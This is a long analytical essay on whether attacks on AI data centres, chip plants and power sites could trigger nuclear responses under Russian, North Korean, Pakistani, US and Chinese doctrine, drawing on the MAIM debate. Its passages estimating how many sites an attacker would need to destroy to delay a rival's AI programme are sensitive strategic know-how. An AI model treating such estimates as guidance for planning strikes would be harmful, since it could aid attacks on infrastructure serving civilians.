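# Declared nuclear doctrines and whether attacks on AI infrastructure could cross their thresholds

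## What a declared nuclear doctrine says and what it leaves open

A declared nuclear doctrine is a government's public account of when it might use nuclear weapons. Russia sets out its doctrine in a presidential document, the *Fundamentals of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence*, adopted in November 2024 (Russian Federation, 2024). The United States states its position in periodic Pentagon reviews, such as the *Nuclear Posture Review* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2018). Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged to use nuclear weapons only if an attacker uses them first, a policy known as no first use.

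None of the three governments appears to mention data centres or artificial intelligence in these statements. This omission has begun to matter because some strategists have proposed sabotaging or bombing the large data centres, full of specialised chips, that a rival needs for advanced AI. These data centres are a country's national compute, and AI infrastructure also includes the chip plants and power supply behind them. If someone attacked AI infrastructure in a nuclear-armed country, the published statements bearing on a nuclear response would be ones officials wrote with other kinds of attack in mind.

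### Public statements, secret plans and decisions in a crisis

Specialists call a government's public statements about nuclear use declaratory policy. Military staffs draw up nuclear war plans from employment guidance, which is mostly secret and can differ from the public statements. Neither determines what a leader would do in a crisis. A trigger is a condition that a doctrine names as making nuclear use possible. A threshold is the level of harm or threat at which the government would actually consider nuclear use. An attack can match a trigger but fall far below the threshold, or cross the threshold without matching any trigger.

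*No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* (Mount, 2024) argues that public declarations do little by themselves to constrain anyone. Adam Mount, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, writes that a declaration matters to the extent that it changes forces, plans and behaviour in a crisis, and that a presidential statement alone changes none of these. The president would also have to issue new guidance, and officials would have to spend years adjusting plans and forces to fit it. Foreign planners know this, and Mount expects American and Chinese planners to keep preparing for the other side's first use whatever either government declares.

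A declared doctrine can allow nuclear use in fewer or more situations than a state would actually consider. The Soviet Union pledged no first use in 1982, but its military leaders secretly kept their existing doctrine, according to Gural in *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition*. This is not strong evidence, since the source is a short essay on a university website, but the pledge probably ruled out nuclear use that Soviet plans still allowed. The US government has always declined to rule out first use, yet Mount reports that most of the American defence community, including officials, regards it as virtually unthinkable. The real threshold for American first use is therefore probably higher than the declared policy suggests.

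Adversaries seem to discount nuclear declarations. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) studied reactions to the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges. It found that adversaries believed a pledge only when relations were already fairly benign or when the pledging state's forces could not have struck first anyway, which are the cases in which the pledge mattered least.

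Declarations still carry information. Narang and Panda (2021) point out in *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use* that allies study them closely, because an ally's existence may depend on an American promise to use nuclear weapons in its defence. Mount observes that officials in Washington often settle policy by arguing over the wording of a review or speech, so the final text reflects a compromise among people who will later advise the president. Russia's doctrine is binding on every government body involved in nuclear deterrence, although it allows for later adjustment and leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the Russian president.

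### Why governments keep triggers vague

Suppose a government promised a nuclear response to any attack on its electricity grid, and an adversary then disabled one substation. The government would have to either start a nuclear war over a substation or show that its promises are empty. Strategists call this a commitment trap. A precise list of triggers also lets an attacker treat anything missing from it as safe to hit. Vague wording avoids both problems because the government can suggest that many kinds of attack might bring a nuclear response without promising one for any of them.

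Perkovich (2026) writes in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* that leaders are vague about nuclear use because they want to keep their freedom of action, maximise an adversary's fear and protect their reputation if they decide not to act. He adds a legal motive. A lawyer for US Strategic Command, which plans American nuclear operations, wrote that the United States avoids direct nuclear threats and prefers to say it is considering all its options. Russia openly lists an adversary's uncertainty about the "scale, time, and place" of nuclear use among its principles of deterrence.

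Some vagueness in nuclear doctrines is not strategic. Perkovich notes that the most senior leaders may not have decided what they would do, or may disagree with one another. A vague phrase may therefore have no precise meaning to find, because nobody in the government ever settled on one. Mount gives the example of the 2018 US review, which introduced the category of non-nuclear strategic attack, an attack without nuclear weapons whose effects are grave enough that the United States might consider a nuclear response. Officials then gave unclear and contradictory accounts of which attacks belonged in the category, including whether cyberattacks did.

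The drawback of vagueness is that adversaries can overestimate or underestimate the threat. Perkovich describes an example of each from 1969. During a border conflict with China, Soviet leaders raised the alert level of missile forces in the Far East, and a Soviet writer with KGB connections hinted in a London newspaper at a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. The historical evidence suggests that Moscow wanted to pressure Beijing into negotiations and never seriously contemplated a nuclear attack. Chinese leaders nevertheless became so alarmed that, in one Chinese scholar's assessment, they saw a later Soviet peace gesture as cover for a surprise invasion. The same year, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger put American nuclear forces on alert to extract concessions over Vietnam, but neither the Soviet nor the Vietnamese government appeared to react.

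Repeated threats make the problem worse. Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich considers only one of them credible, because he requires a threat to come with an explicit demand and physical preparations. He worries that people who hear the word "threat" 134 times with no consequence will be slow to notice the credible one.

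### Four kinds of trigger

The conditions in published doctrines sort fairly well into four kinds, according to what a government would have to establish before invoking them.

Some triggers depend on the weapon the attacker uses. Russia and North Korea both list attacks with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, which include chemical and biological weapons. A no-first-use pledge leaves a nuclear attack as the only trigger.

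Other clauses depend on the harm done, such as Russia's on conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Scale matters a great deal for these clauses, since the loss of a hundred buildings might qualify when the loss of one would hardly do so.

Target triggers, by contrast, depend on what is attacked, so a small amount of damage can be enough. Russia's document covers attacks on critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a response by its nuclear forces. A cheap attack on a single site could meet that condition without killing anyone.

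The last kind of condition depends on warning of an attack under way. Russia lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against its territory, and on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border. These conditions can be met before anything has exploded, when the defender may not know the attacker's targets.

North Korea's nuclear doctrine includes an explicit target trigger. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, quotes the relevant condition in the law that parliament passed in September 2022 as a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" that has been "judged to be on the horizon". The Japan Institute of International Affairs (2023) gives nearly the same English wording and makes clear that the condition covers attacks already launched as well as imminent ones. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear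 Weapons* has "lethal" for "fatal" and "targets" for "objects", so little should be inferred from any single English word. The clause combines three of the four kinds of trigger: "strategic objects" describes a target, "fatal" describes a degree of harm, and "on the horizon" allows nuclear use on warning. It does not require the attacker to use a nuclear weapon.

Which objects are strategic? The condition gives no list. A dam or a missile factory could plausibly count, and North Korea could add a data centre without changing a word of the law. The law's other conditions are hardly tighter. They cover:

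- an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, or one that seems imminent;
- a nuclear or non-nuclear attack, actual or imminent, on the leadership or the nuclear command organisation;
- an operational need to stop a war from expanding or dragging on, and to take the initiative in it;
- a catastrophic crisis that threatens the existence of the state or the safety of the people.

Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, concludes in APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the five conditions together cover almost every conceivable crisis, even one with internal political or economic causes. An adversary can learn little from such a broad list of triggers about which actions are safe.

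Pakistan supplies the clearest harm trigger, though with weaker documentation. It publishes no regular official statement of its doctrine, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) note in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that public knowledge of it usually comes from retired officials speaking in a personal capacity. The best-known list of triggers appears in *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan* by Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002), two Italian physicists who visited Islamabad around the turn of 2002. They report that General Khalid Kidwai, then head of the division that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, told them Pakistan would use these weapons only if its existence as a state were at stake. He named four ways India could bring that about: conquering a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroying a large part of its land or air forces, "economic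 strangling", and political destabilisation or large-scale internal subversion.

A footnote gives two examples of economic strangling, a naval blockade and the stopping of the waters of the Indus river. Neither requires an attacker to blow anything up. The threshold depends on the effect on the country, so a sufficiently ruinous attack on some other economic lifeline would seem to fit as well. Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini warn that the words they put in quotation marks reproduce the precise meaning of what they heard, "if not the exact letter", so "economic strangling" is a reported threshold and cannot be read as closely as a legal text.

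The two visitors asked Kidwai whether his conditions were too broad and vague. He replied that rational decision-making would keep both countries well away from the nuclear threshold. This did not reassure them, which is understandable, because an adversary needs some idea of where the threshold is to stay away from it.

### Reserving a right and making a commitment

Most triggers permit nuclear use without requiring it. Russia "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances and lists conditions that "enable the possibility" of use. If an attack met all of those conditions and the president did nothing, he would not have broken a promise. North Korea likewise lists five conditions under which it could use nuclear weapons.

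Another article of the North Korean law, by contrast, commits the country to a nuclear response. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the command-and-control system of the nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. (Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, computers and communications by which a leader learns of an attack and orders a nuclear response.) Davenport reads the article as meant to deter a strike on the leadership by showing that killing Kim Jong Un would not disarm the country.

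A commitment makes a threat more believable but removes the chance to reconsider. Jun argues that the automatic clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. But a written commitment is only declaratory policy. Somebody else must have the authority to launch a strike after the leader's death. The Japan Institute of International Affairs doubts that Kim would give front-line commanders that authority, because central control of nuclear weapons helps keep the army loyal to the party. Davenport adds that the legislature that passed the law is largely symbolic and unlikely to enforce it. The German broadcaster DW reported that North Korea has since written its nuclear-force policy into its constitution. This makes the policy more formal, but it remains unclear whether anyone would carry out the automatic strike.

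### Three questions and four test strikes

Because words, interpretation and action can come apart at each step, every clause in the Russian, Chinese and American doctrines needs three separate questions:

1. Does the attack fall within the words?
2. Would the government read it that way?
3. Would the government act on that reading?

A yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the others. Even officials of the government that wrote a phrase can disagree on the second, as the dispute over cyberattacks in the 2018 US review shows. On the third, there is strong historical reason for doubt, because, as Perkovich points out, no leader has ever detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict where the other side could respond in kind. When he assesses a nuclear threat, he asks not only whether the losses suffered match the doctrine's criteria, but also whether the leader with launch authority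 made the statement, whether it contains a clear demand, and whether the danger requires immediate action. He gives more weight to physical preparations to arm and launch weapons than to all but the most explicit words.

The questions need definite attacks to work on. Four imagined ones, all against AI infrastructure in a nuclear-armed country, serve for all three doctrines.

| | Means | Scale | Location |
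|---|---|---|---|
| Test strike 1 | Covert cyber sabotage | One AI training site | Away from nuclear forces |
| Test strike 2 | Conventional strike | One data centre, few deaths | Remote |
| Test strike 3 | Conventional strikes | Several dozen data centres, chip plants and power sites | Across the country |
| Test strike 4 | As in test strike 3 | As in test strike 3 | Some targets adjoin or serve nuclear forces, warning systems or nuclear command |

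Each row differs from the next mainly in a feature that some kind of trigger depends on. An open strike, unlike sabotage, puts weapons in the air, which warning sensors may detect and which no government can easily pretend not to have noticed. Attacking several dozen sites instead of one data centre does more harm by the same means, and so bears on clauses about sovereignty, territory or the survival of the state. The last row has the same number of targets, but some are beside equipment that nuclear forces need, a condition known as entanglement. An attacker who wanted only to destroy AI chips could then meet a target trigger by mistake.

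## What a large attack on a country's AI computing capacity would involve

Strategists discuss attacks on data centres because they fear what a rival might build there. The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs an AI safety research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

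If the United States came close to building such a system, Chinese leaders would have two reasons to stop the project. The American government might use the system to locate every Chinese missile launcher and submarine, or to build a missile defence that worked, and China's nuclear weapons would then no longer protect the country. The developers might also lose control of the system, which could endanger China along with everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any great power in China's position to try to stop the project.

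Hendrycks and colleagues also think wrecking a project is much easier than protecting it. No current defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. A government that expects its rivals to wreck a project has less reason to begin it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. They claim that the standoff already exists and that governments should work to keep it stable.

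### From espionage to missile strikes

The sabotage could take many forms, and Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them in order of severity:

1. espionage against a rival's AI developers and their facilities;
2. covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade a training run;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
4. physical attacks on data centres or power plants;
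5. broader hostilities, including large attacks on many data centres and threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Test strike 1 belongs on the second step, test strike 2 on the fourth and test strike 3 on the fifth. Hendrycks and colleagues, who popularized MAIM, expect the fifth step only in dire circumstances and consider even the fourth probably unnecessary. They would prefer quiet sabotage, and they place an attack on dozens of sites among the acts of a wider war.

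Several of their recommendations aim to keep a conflict on the lower steps of escalation. Governments should explain the steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They should also get better at disrupting AI projects by hacking, which would leave less reason to use missiles. Countries should build large data centres in remote areas, much as the superpowers placed missile silos away from big cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

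### The risk of nuclear escalation

An attack on AI infrastructure meant to prevent a catastrophe could lead to nuclear war. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a government could deter sabotage by threatening to escalate in response. They interpret the 2018 US nuclear review to mean that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would then risk nuclear war by hacking an American AI project, and the risk would be greater if it fired a missile at a data centre. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination.

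This reading of the review is too certain, because American officials contradicted one another about whether cyberattacks counted. But the argument still holds, because a Chinese planner would have a reason to hesitate even if a nuclear response seemed merely possible.

A commenter defending MAIM beneath the article argues that governments could agree on what they would not tolerate, such as a project that sets thousands of AI systems to do AI research without human help. Such a project would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and sabotage it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the think tank IAPS, lists a similar counterargument that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before an all-out war.

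Both replies depend on the milder steps working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that these steps will keep working. They argue that developers may make their projects very hard to hack or infiltrate, perhaps with AI systems that find and fix security flaws, which would leave only the threat of missiles. They imagine a government that wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, considers firing missiles at it, and so risks nuclear escalation. They add that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely achieved a large effect with cyberattacks in wartime.

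Delaney concludes that a government that wants MAIM to last should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can hack its data centres rather than bomb them. It should also build them away from critical military and civilian infrastructure. He worries that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim might see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

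The attacker could be the first to use a nuclear weapon. Delaney's list of actions China might take runs from cyberattacks through assassinations and conventional missile strikes to tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. The last item is a nuclear detonation high above the United States that would damage electronics across the continent. He thinks the likelihood falls steeply along the list. Using either of the last two options would already start a nuclear war, so it would no longer matter whether the loss of data centres met a trigger for nuclear use.

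Delaney also roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but the third implies a 40% chance that the United States would not back down after serious sabotage. That 40% includes cases in which the government simply moves its work to protected sites, so it is not an estimate of the chance of war.

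Escalation risk is a weaker objection to MAIM because the alternative, an unrestrained race, could also end in nuclear war. AI might help one side find the other's submarines and mobile missiles, and military leaders might have less time to make decisions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who make this point, do not claim to know whether MAIM or a race carries the higher nuclear risk.

### How much an attacker would have to destroy

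The scale of a serious attack depends on how much destruction would slow a rival down. One researcher has roughly estimated this by simulating strikes on American and Chinese compute. The simulation starts from the amount of effective compute a developer would need to train a superintelligence. Effective compute counts both the chips and the software improvements that let developers do more with the same chips.

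The simulation combines this goal with a forecast of global chip supply, estimates of each country's share and a model of how quickly software improves. The researcher then removes some of a country's compute on a chosen date, recalculates its progress and measures how much later the country reaches the goal.

In the mildest scenarios, the attacker hits either the largest data centres or the factories that make and package AI chips. Destroying 50 to 90% of a country's existing compute causes little delay on its own, because the country adds more compute each year than the year before, and the loss soon becomes comparatively small. Attacks on chip production cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long. However, they work best early, when there is the least evidence that the country's AI is dangerous. By the time there is more evidence, the country has already installed most of the chips it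 needs.

The middle scenario combines the two kinds of target. Its main advantage is that the attack stays effective later into development; the longest delay increases only modestly. In the extreme scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of whatever the defender adds each month, indefinitely. This slows the defender much more, but it requires a continuing bombing campaign against a nuclear-armed country.

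The researcher suggests treating such attacks as causing a delay of roughly one to five years. In these estimates, no attack in the last year before superintelligence would cause a delay of more than three years. A conservative estimate is several dozen targets across data centres and the chip supply chain.

After an attack, the defender's government could recover much of the loss without building anything by giving most of the surviving compute to the leading AI company. In the simulation, that company receives nine tenths of the remaining compute, stops serving customers and uses all of its compute for research. This nearly cancels the delay from the middle scenario. After a lighter attack, the company can have more compute for research than it would have had in peacetime.

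These results rest on some large assumptions:

- The defender keeps building at its planned pace whatever the cost. Investors and insurers would probably hesitate to pay for new data centres after an attack, so the true delay could be longer if the government did not replace their money.
- AI speeds up AI research as it improves. If software progress turns out slower, lost chips will matter more.
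- China holds 14% of the world's AI compute at the start and 9% by the time of the attack. Both figures are uncertain.
- The attacker succeeds in destroying the chosen share. The simulation does not test whether missiles would get through, or what the victim would do in return.

The exact delays are therefore not very reliable. I am more inclined to believe the general pattern that destroying one data centre causes almost no delay, because it follows from how quickly countries add new chips.

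 An attacker who seriously wanted to stop a rival would be drawn towards something like test strike 3, and perhaps towards repeating it.

### Where the compute is

The three countries have very different amounts of AI computing capacity to lose. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Russia shares the remaining 18% with every other country. Its portion is probably small, since Delaney describes Russia as unable to compete in AI.

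The Chinese figure is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing as a lower bound, because China's infrastructure is opaque and the data cover only part of it. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

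An estimated 44% of global AI compute was in 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the top three at about 1,037, 946 and 824 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. China's sites appear to be much smaller. One large Huawei data centre has about 7% of the computing capacity of the 946-megawatt site.

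Even so, several dozen strikes would not eliminate American compute today. If all 86 sites were in the United States, they would hold about 61% of the country's total (44% divided by 72%). This is a rough ceiling because the two percentages come from different datasets, but it is well below the 90% loss in the harsher simulated attacks. The ceiling may rise, since the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

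Chip production is even more concentrated, but mostly outside the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. An attacker who wanted to cut off America's chip supply would have to strike mainly in Taiwan, which raises different nuclear questions from a strike on American soil. Such an attack would also hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions.

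### What the country would lose

An attack on dozens of sites would be meant to destroy research capacity, but much of the damage would fall on cloud companies, their customers and everyday AI services. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to allow inspections partly so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer products.

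Such an attack could quickly disrupt ordinary businesses. When Iran struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf in 2026, banks and payment platforms lost digital services, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute. Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets.

Vogt and Kollars, who write in a personal capacity, expect enormous economic and military value to be concentrated in a few dozen very large campuses. Governments may not disclose which sites run military or intelligence work, so an attacker could disable some of that work without intending to. Vogt and Kollars also note that the United States and China keep most of their data centres on home soil, which gives some protection against all but the most aggressive attacks. It also means that any missile strike on those sites would be an attack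 on a nuclear power's own territory.

The number of deaths could vary widely. Data centres hold few people, and developers plan to build 67% of new American facilities in rural areas. An attack on the power plants and lines that supply them could also kill few people directly, but it could cause many deaths through a long blackout because the same plants and lines may serve homes and hospitals.

### Test strikes 2 and 3 in numbers

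Suppose the target is the United States, and each data centre hit is average in size for the 86 that Epoch AI tracks. Each then holds about 0.5% of the world's AI compute (44% divided by 86), or 0.7% of America's. Suppose also that test strike 3 destroys thirty data centres, five chip plants and ten power sites, killing ten people at each of these 45 sites. The number of deaths is purely an assumption.

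| | Test strike 2 | Test strike 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites destroyed | 1 | 45 |
| Share of American AI compute lost | 0.7% | 21% |
| Time for new chips to make up the loss | About 2 days | About 2 months, if deliveries continue |
| Immediate deaths | 10 | 450 |

The recovery times are based on Stanford HAI's finding that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If American compute grows at that rate, the United States would recover from losing a fraction *f* of its stock in ln(1 + *f*) / ln(3.3) years. The two-month estimate for test strike 3 is too short, because the attacker has also hit chip plants and power sites, and new chips need buildings and electricity. The formula also covers only the national total, and the owners of the site destroyed in test strike 2 might need years to rebuild it.

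The choice of sites changes the result considerably. An older count, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, put about 15% of the world's AI compute in 13 large American sites, which would be about 21% of the American total. Epoch AI's *Data centers* usually treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, so even test strike 2 could involve several buildings.

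In China the same number of strikes could remove a much larger share of national compute. The thirty data centres in the example hold about 15% of the world's AI compute, more than Epoch AI attributes to all of China. Russia may not have thirty large AI data centres. Test strike 3 there would probably damage the electricity supply more than AI, and Russian leaders would judge the attack accordingly.

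## Russia: a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity

Russia's current doctrine dates from 19 November 2024, when Vladimir Putin approved it by executive order to replace the June 2020 version. Only two of its 26 paragraphs, 18 and 19, set out when Russia might use nuclear weapons. The doctrine does not contain the word "cyber". Russia does not seem to have revised it since. In an article of November 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, quoted paragraph 19 as the version in force. Kommersant printed long extracts from the article in *«Это должны в полной мере осознать все, кто сегодня играет с огнем»*.

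The official English text, published by Russia's foreign ministry, is mostly reliable. *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024) is an informal translation by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College, with the Russian original attached. The two translations differ in a few places, and the original helps to decide between them. For instance, the institute translates the same Russian adjective differently in "critical threat" (paragraph 18) and "grave threat" (paragraph 19).

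### The two paragraphs on nuclear use

Under paragraph 18, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy has used nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies. It also reserves that right if an enemy has attacked Russia or Belarus with conventional weapons and created a critical threat to "their sovereignty and (or) territorial integrity". The "and (or)" means that a threat to either one would be enough.

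Paragraph 19 lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), a translation of the previous doctrine by the American research organisation CNA, shows which are new.

| Condition | 2020 doctrine | 2024 doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Missile warning | Reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies | Unchanged |
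| (b) Weapons of mass destruction | An enemy uses them on the territory of Russia or its allies | Also covers Russian forces and facilities abroad |
| (c) Nuclear response | Enemy actions affect critically important sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response | Essentially unchanged |
| (d) Conventional attack | The attack puts the existence of the Russian state in jeopardy | The attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
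| (e) Massive launch | No such condition | Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons that cross Russia's border |

Condition (a) does not require the missiles to carry nuclear warheads, and Russian radar operators could not tell whether they did. Condition (b) is the simplest of the five to apply to AI infrastructure, because a nuclear strike on a Russian data centre would meet it whatever the data centre was for.

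The document does not explain how paragraphs 18 and 19 fit together. Conditions (b) and (d) roughly repeat the two cases in paragraph 18, but the other three have no counterpart there. Those three could be separate grounds for nuclear use, or they could be signs that an attack of the kind in paragraph 18 has begun. On the second reading, a massive launch would count only because something much worse usually follows it. The difference matters a great deal for an attack on data centres, which might involve a hundred missiles without endangering the state.

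### What replaced a threat to the existence of the state

Russia's earlier doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if "the very existence of the state" was in jeopardy. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), dates that condition to 2010.

*The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) describes how the old wording made it harder for Russia to threaten nuclear use over Ukraine. After other countries protested at Putin's nuclear threats in early 2022, Russian officials cited the doctrine to show that they had no plans to use nuclear weapons there. Russia had started the war and could stop it by withdrawing, so it could not credibly claim that a defeat would end its existence. That autumn, as its army retreated, Russia annexed the Ukrainian regions it held and promised to protect them by all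 available means. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, thinks the annexation was an attempt to present the loss of those regions as an existential threat. The argument was weak because most of the world did not recognise the annexation, and he takes the 2024 revision as a sign that Russian leaders knew it was weak.

The drafting history fits his account. When Putin previewed the changes on 25 September 2024, he spoke of a critical threat to "our sovereignty", according to *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024). The final text added territorial integrity, which would be natural for a government that wanted its nuclear threats to cover disputed land. Podvig is not sure that the new wording strengthens the case for defending unrecognised conquests.

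On its face, the new test is easier to meet, because a country can lose a province, or control over some of its own affairs, and still exist. But the difference may be smaller than it looks. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, collected comments on the doctrine from six Russian specialists. One of them, Oleg Krivolapov, suspects that the new phrase simply explains what the old one meant.

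Russia's broader Military Doctrine of 2014 also uses the old test, which refers to the existence of the state, and Podvig describes that doctrine as still current. Russia therefore has two public documents with different tests for using nuclear weapons.

### Military risks and joint attacks

Paragraph 15 lists ten "military risks", up from six in 2020. They include an adversary's possession of nuclear weapons, large exercises near Russia's borders, and attempts to cut off part of its territory. Russia says that these risks could develop into threats of aggression and that its nuclear forces exist to counter them. But the risks are not in themselves a reason to use nuclear weapons, as Pyotr Topychkanov points out in the collection by Krivolapov and colleagues. If they were, the existence of the American arsenal would permit a Russian nuclear strike at any time.

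One of the new risks, attacks on "environmentally hazardous facilities", could arise in an attack on AI infrastructure. Krivolapov takes the phrase to mean nuclear power plants, hydroelectric dams and similar sites whose destruction might kill many people. Bombing a dam to cut power to data centres would be something Russia had warned about in advance. Russia's doctrine would still allow a nuclear response only if one of the five conditions in paragraph 19 were met.

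Under paragraph 10, Russia would regard an attack by one member of an alliance as an attack by the whole alliance. Under paragraph 11, it would regard an attack by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a nuclear state" as a joint attack by both. If a non-nuclear NATO member bombed a Russian data centre using American satellite images, Russia could hold the United States responsible under paragraph 11 and every other NATO country responsible under paragraph 10. Krivolapov thinks paragraph 10 is meant to stop NATO from passing off one member's participation in a war as that country's private initiative.

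In 1995 Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unless they attacked in alliance with a nuclear state. Liang and Mutalov note that the new joint-attack clause closely follows that exception. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, nevertheless sees a major expansion in practice in *The Implications of Russia’s New Nuclear Doctrine* (2025), because Russia now applies the idea to a country that it invaded and that nuclear states are helping to defend.

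Neither paragraph sets a condition for nuclear use. Russia could blame more countries for an attack, but the attack would still have to do as much harm, or come with as much warning, as before. Sabotage by American agents that met none of the five conditions would still meet none if a second country helped.

### Whether sovereignty includes technology

The word "sovereignty" appears in paragraphs 4, 18 and 19 of the doctrine, always next to "territorial integrity", and is never defined. Technological sovereignty usually means a country's ability to develop and make important technologies without depending on foreigners. A government that thought of AI in this way could describe the destruction of its main data centres as an attack on its sovereignty. Without a definition, it is unclear whether such an attack would fall under the doctrine.

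Schneider considers the term "potentially very permissive", pointing out that Putin in 2014 called cyber espionage "a direct violation of the state's sovereignty". By that standard, destroying a data center would surely violate sovereignty too, but the doctrine requires a critical threat, which is a much higher bar. Governments constantly spy on one another's computers and could not sensibly treat every case as grounds for nuclear war.

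Medvedev's article of November 2026 is partly about the meaning of sovereignty. *Медведев* (2026), a summary in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that he traces the idea from the absolute power described by the sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin to the limits that constitutions and international law now impose. Medvedev treats sovereignty as the condition that lets a state choose its own means of security, and he argues that only the state itself can agree to restrict it. In this political and legal sense, sovereignty is about who decides, and losing some AI chips would not hand Russian decisions to anyone else. A Russian leader could reply that a country without advanced AI would sooner or later have to obey a country that had it. But the threat would then come from the rival's AI, and the lost data centres would matter mainly because Russia had needed them to catch up.

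A firmer reason for doubt is that condition (d) covers only aggression with conventional weapons. A complete embargo on AI chips could damage Russia's technological sovereignty far more than a missile would, yet it would fall outside the condition because nobody had used a weapon. The doctrine therefore covers, at most, the part of technological sovereignty that an armed attack might destroy, and only if the loss is critical.

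A speech or industrial strategy that treats AI as a matter of sovereignty is therefore weak evidence that Russia would defend data centres with nuclear weapons. A statement by Putin linking data centres to nuclear use would be much stronger evidence. The doctrine leaves room for such a statement, since paragraph 8 allows for changes to the doctrine and paragraph 16(c) makes an adversary's uncertainty a principle of deterrence. An attacker could not safely assume that the doctrine excludes data centres.

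### Cyberattacks

Computer code is not normally considered a conventional weapon. The weapons that Russia names as dangers in paragraph 15 include missiles, drones and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, but not malicious software. On the plainest reading, a cyberattack that blacked out Moscow would not meet condition (d), however much harm it did. Russia could claim otherwise, because the document defines neither "conventional weapons" nor "aggression".

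Condition (c) is different because its wording easily covers hacking. The official English text refers to "actions by an adversary" that affect certain sites, while the Russia Maritime Studies Institute translates this as "a strike", which suggests explosives. The official version is the better guide here because the Russian word, *vozdeystvie*, means something close to "effect" or "influence".

The site must also be one whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, but the enemy does not have to succeed in disabling it. A failed attempt to hack a computer that carries launch orders could therefore qualify. Sabotage that completely disabled an ordinary AI training site would not qualify unless the site also served nuclear forces.

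A cyberattack that ruined much of the civilian economy might therefore match none of the conditions, while a minor intrusion into certain military networks could match (c).

### How large is a massive launch?

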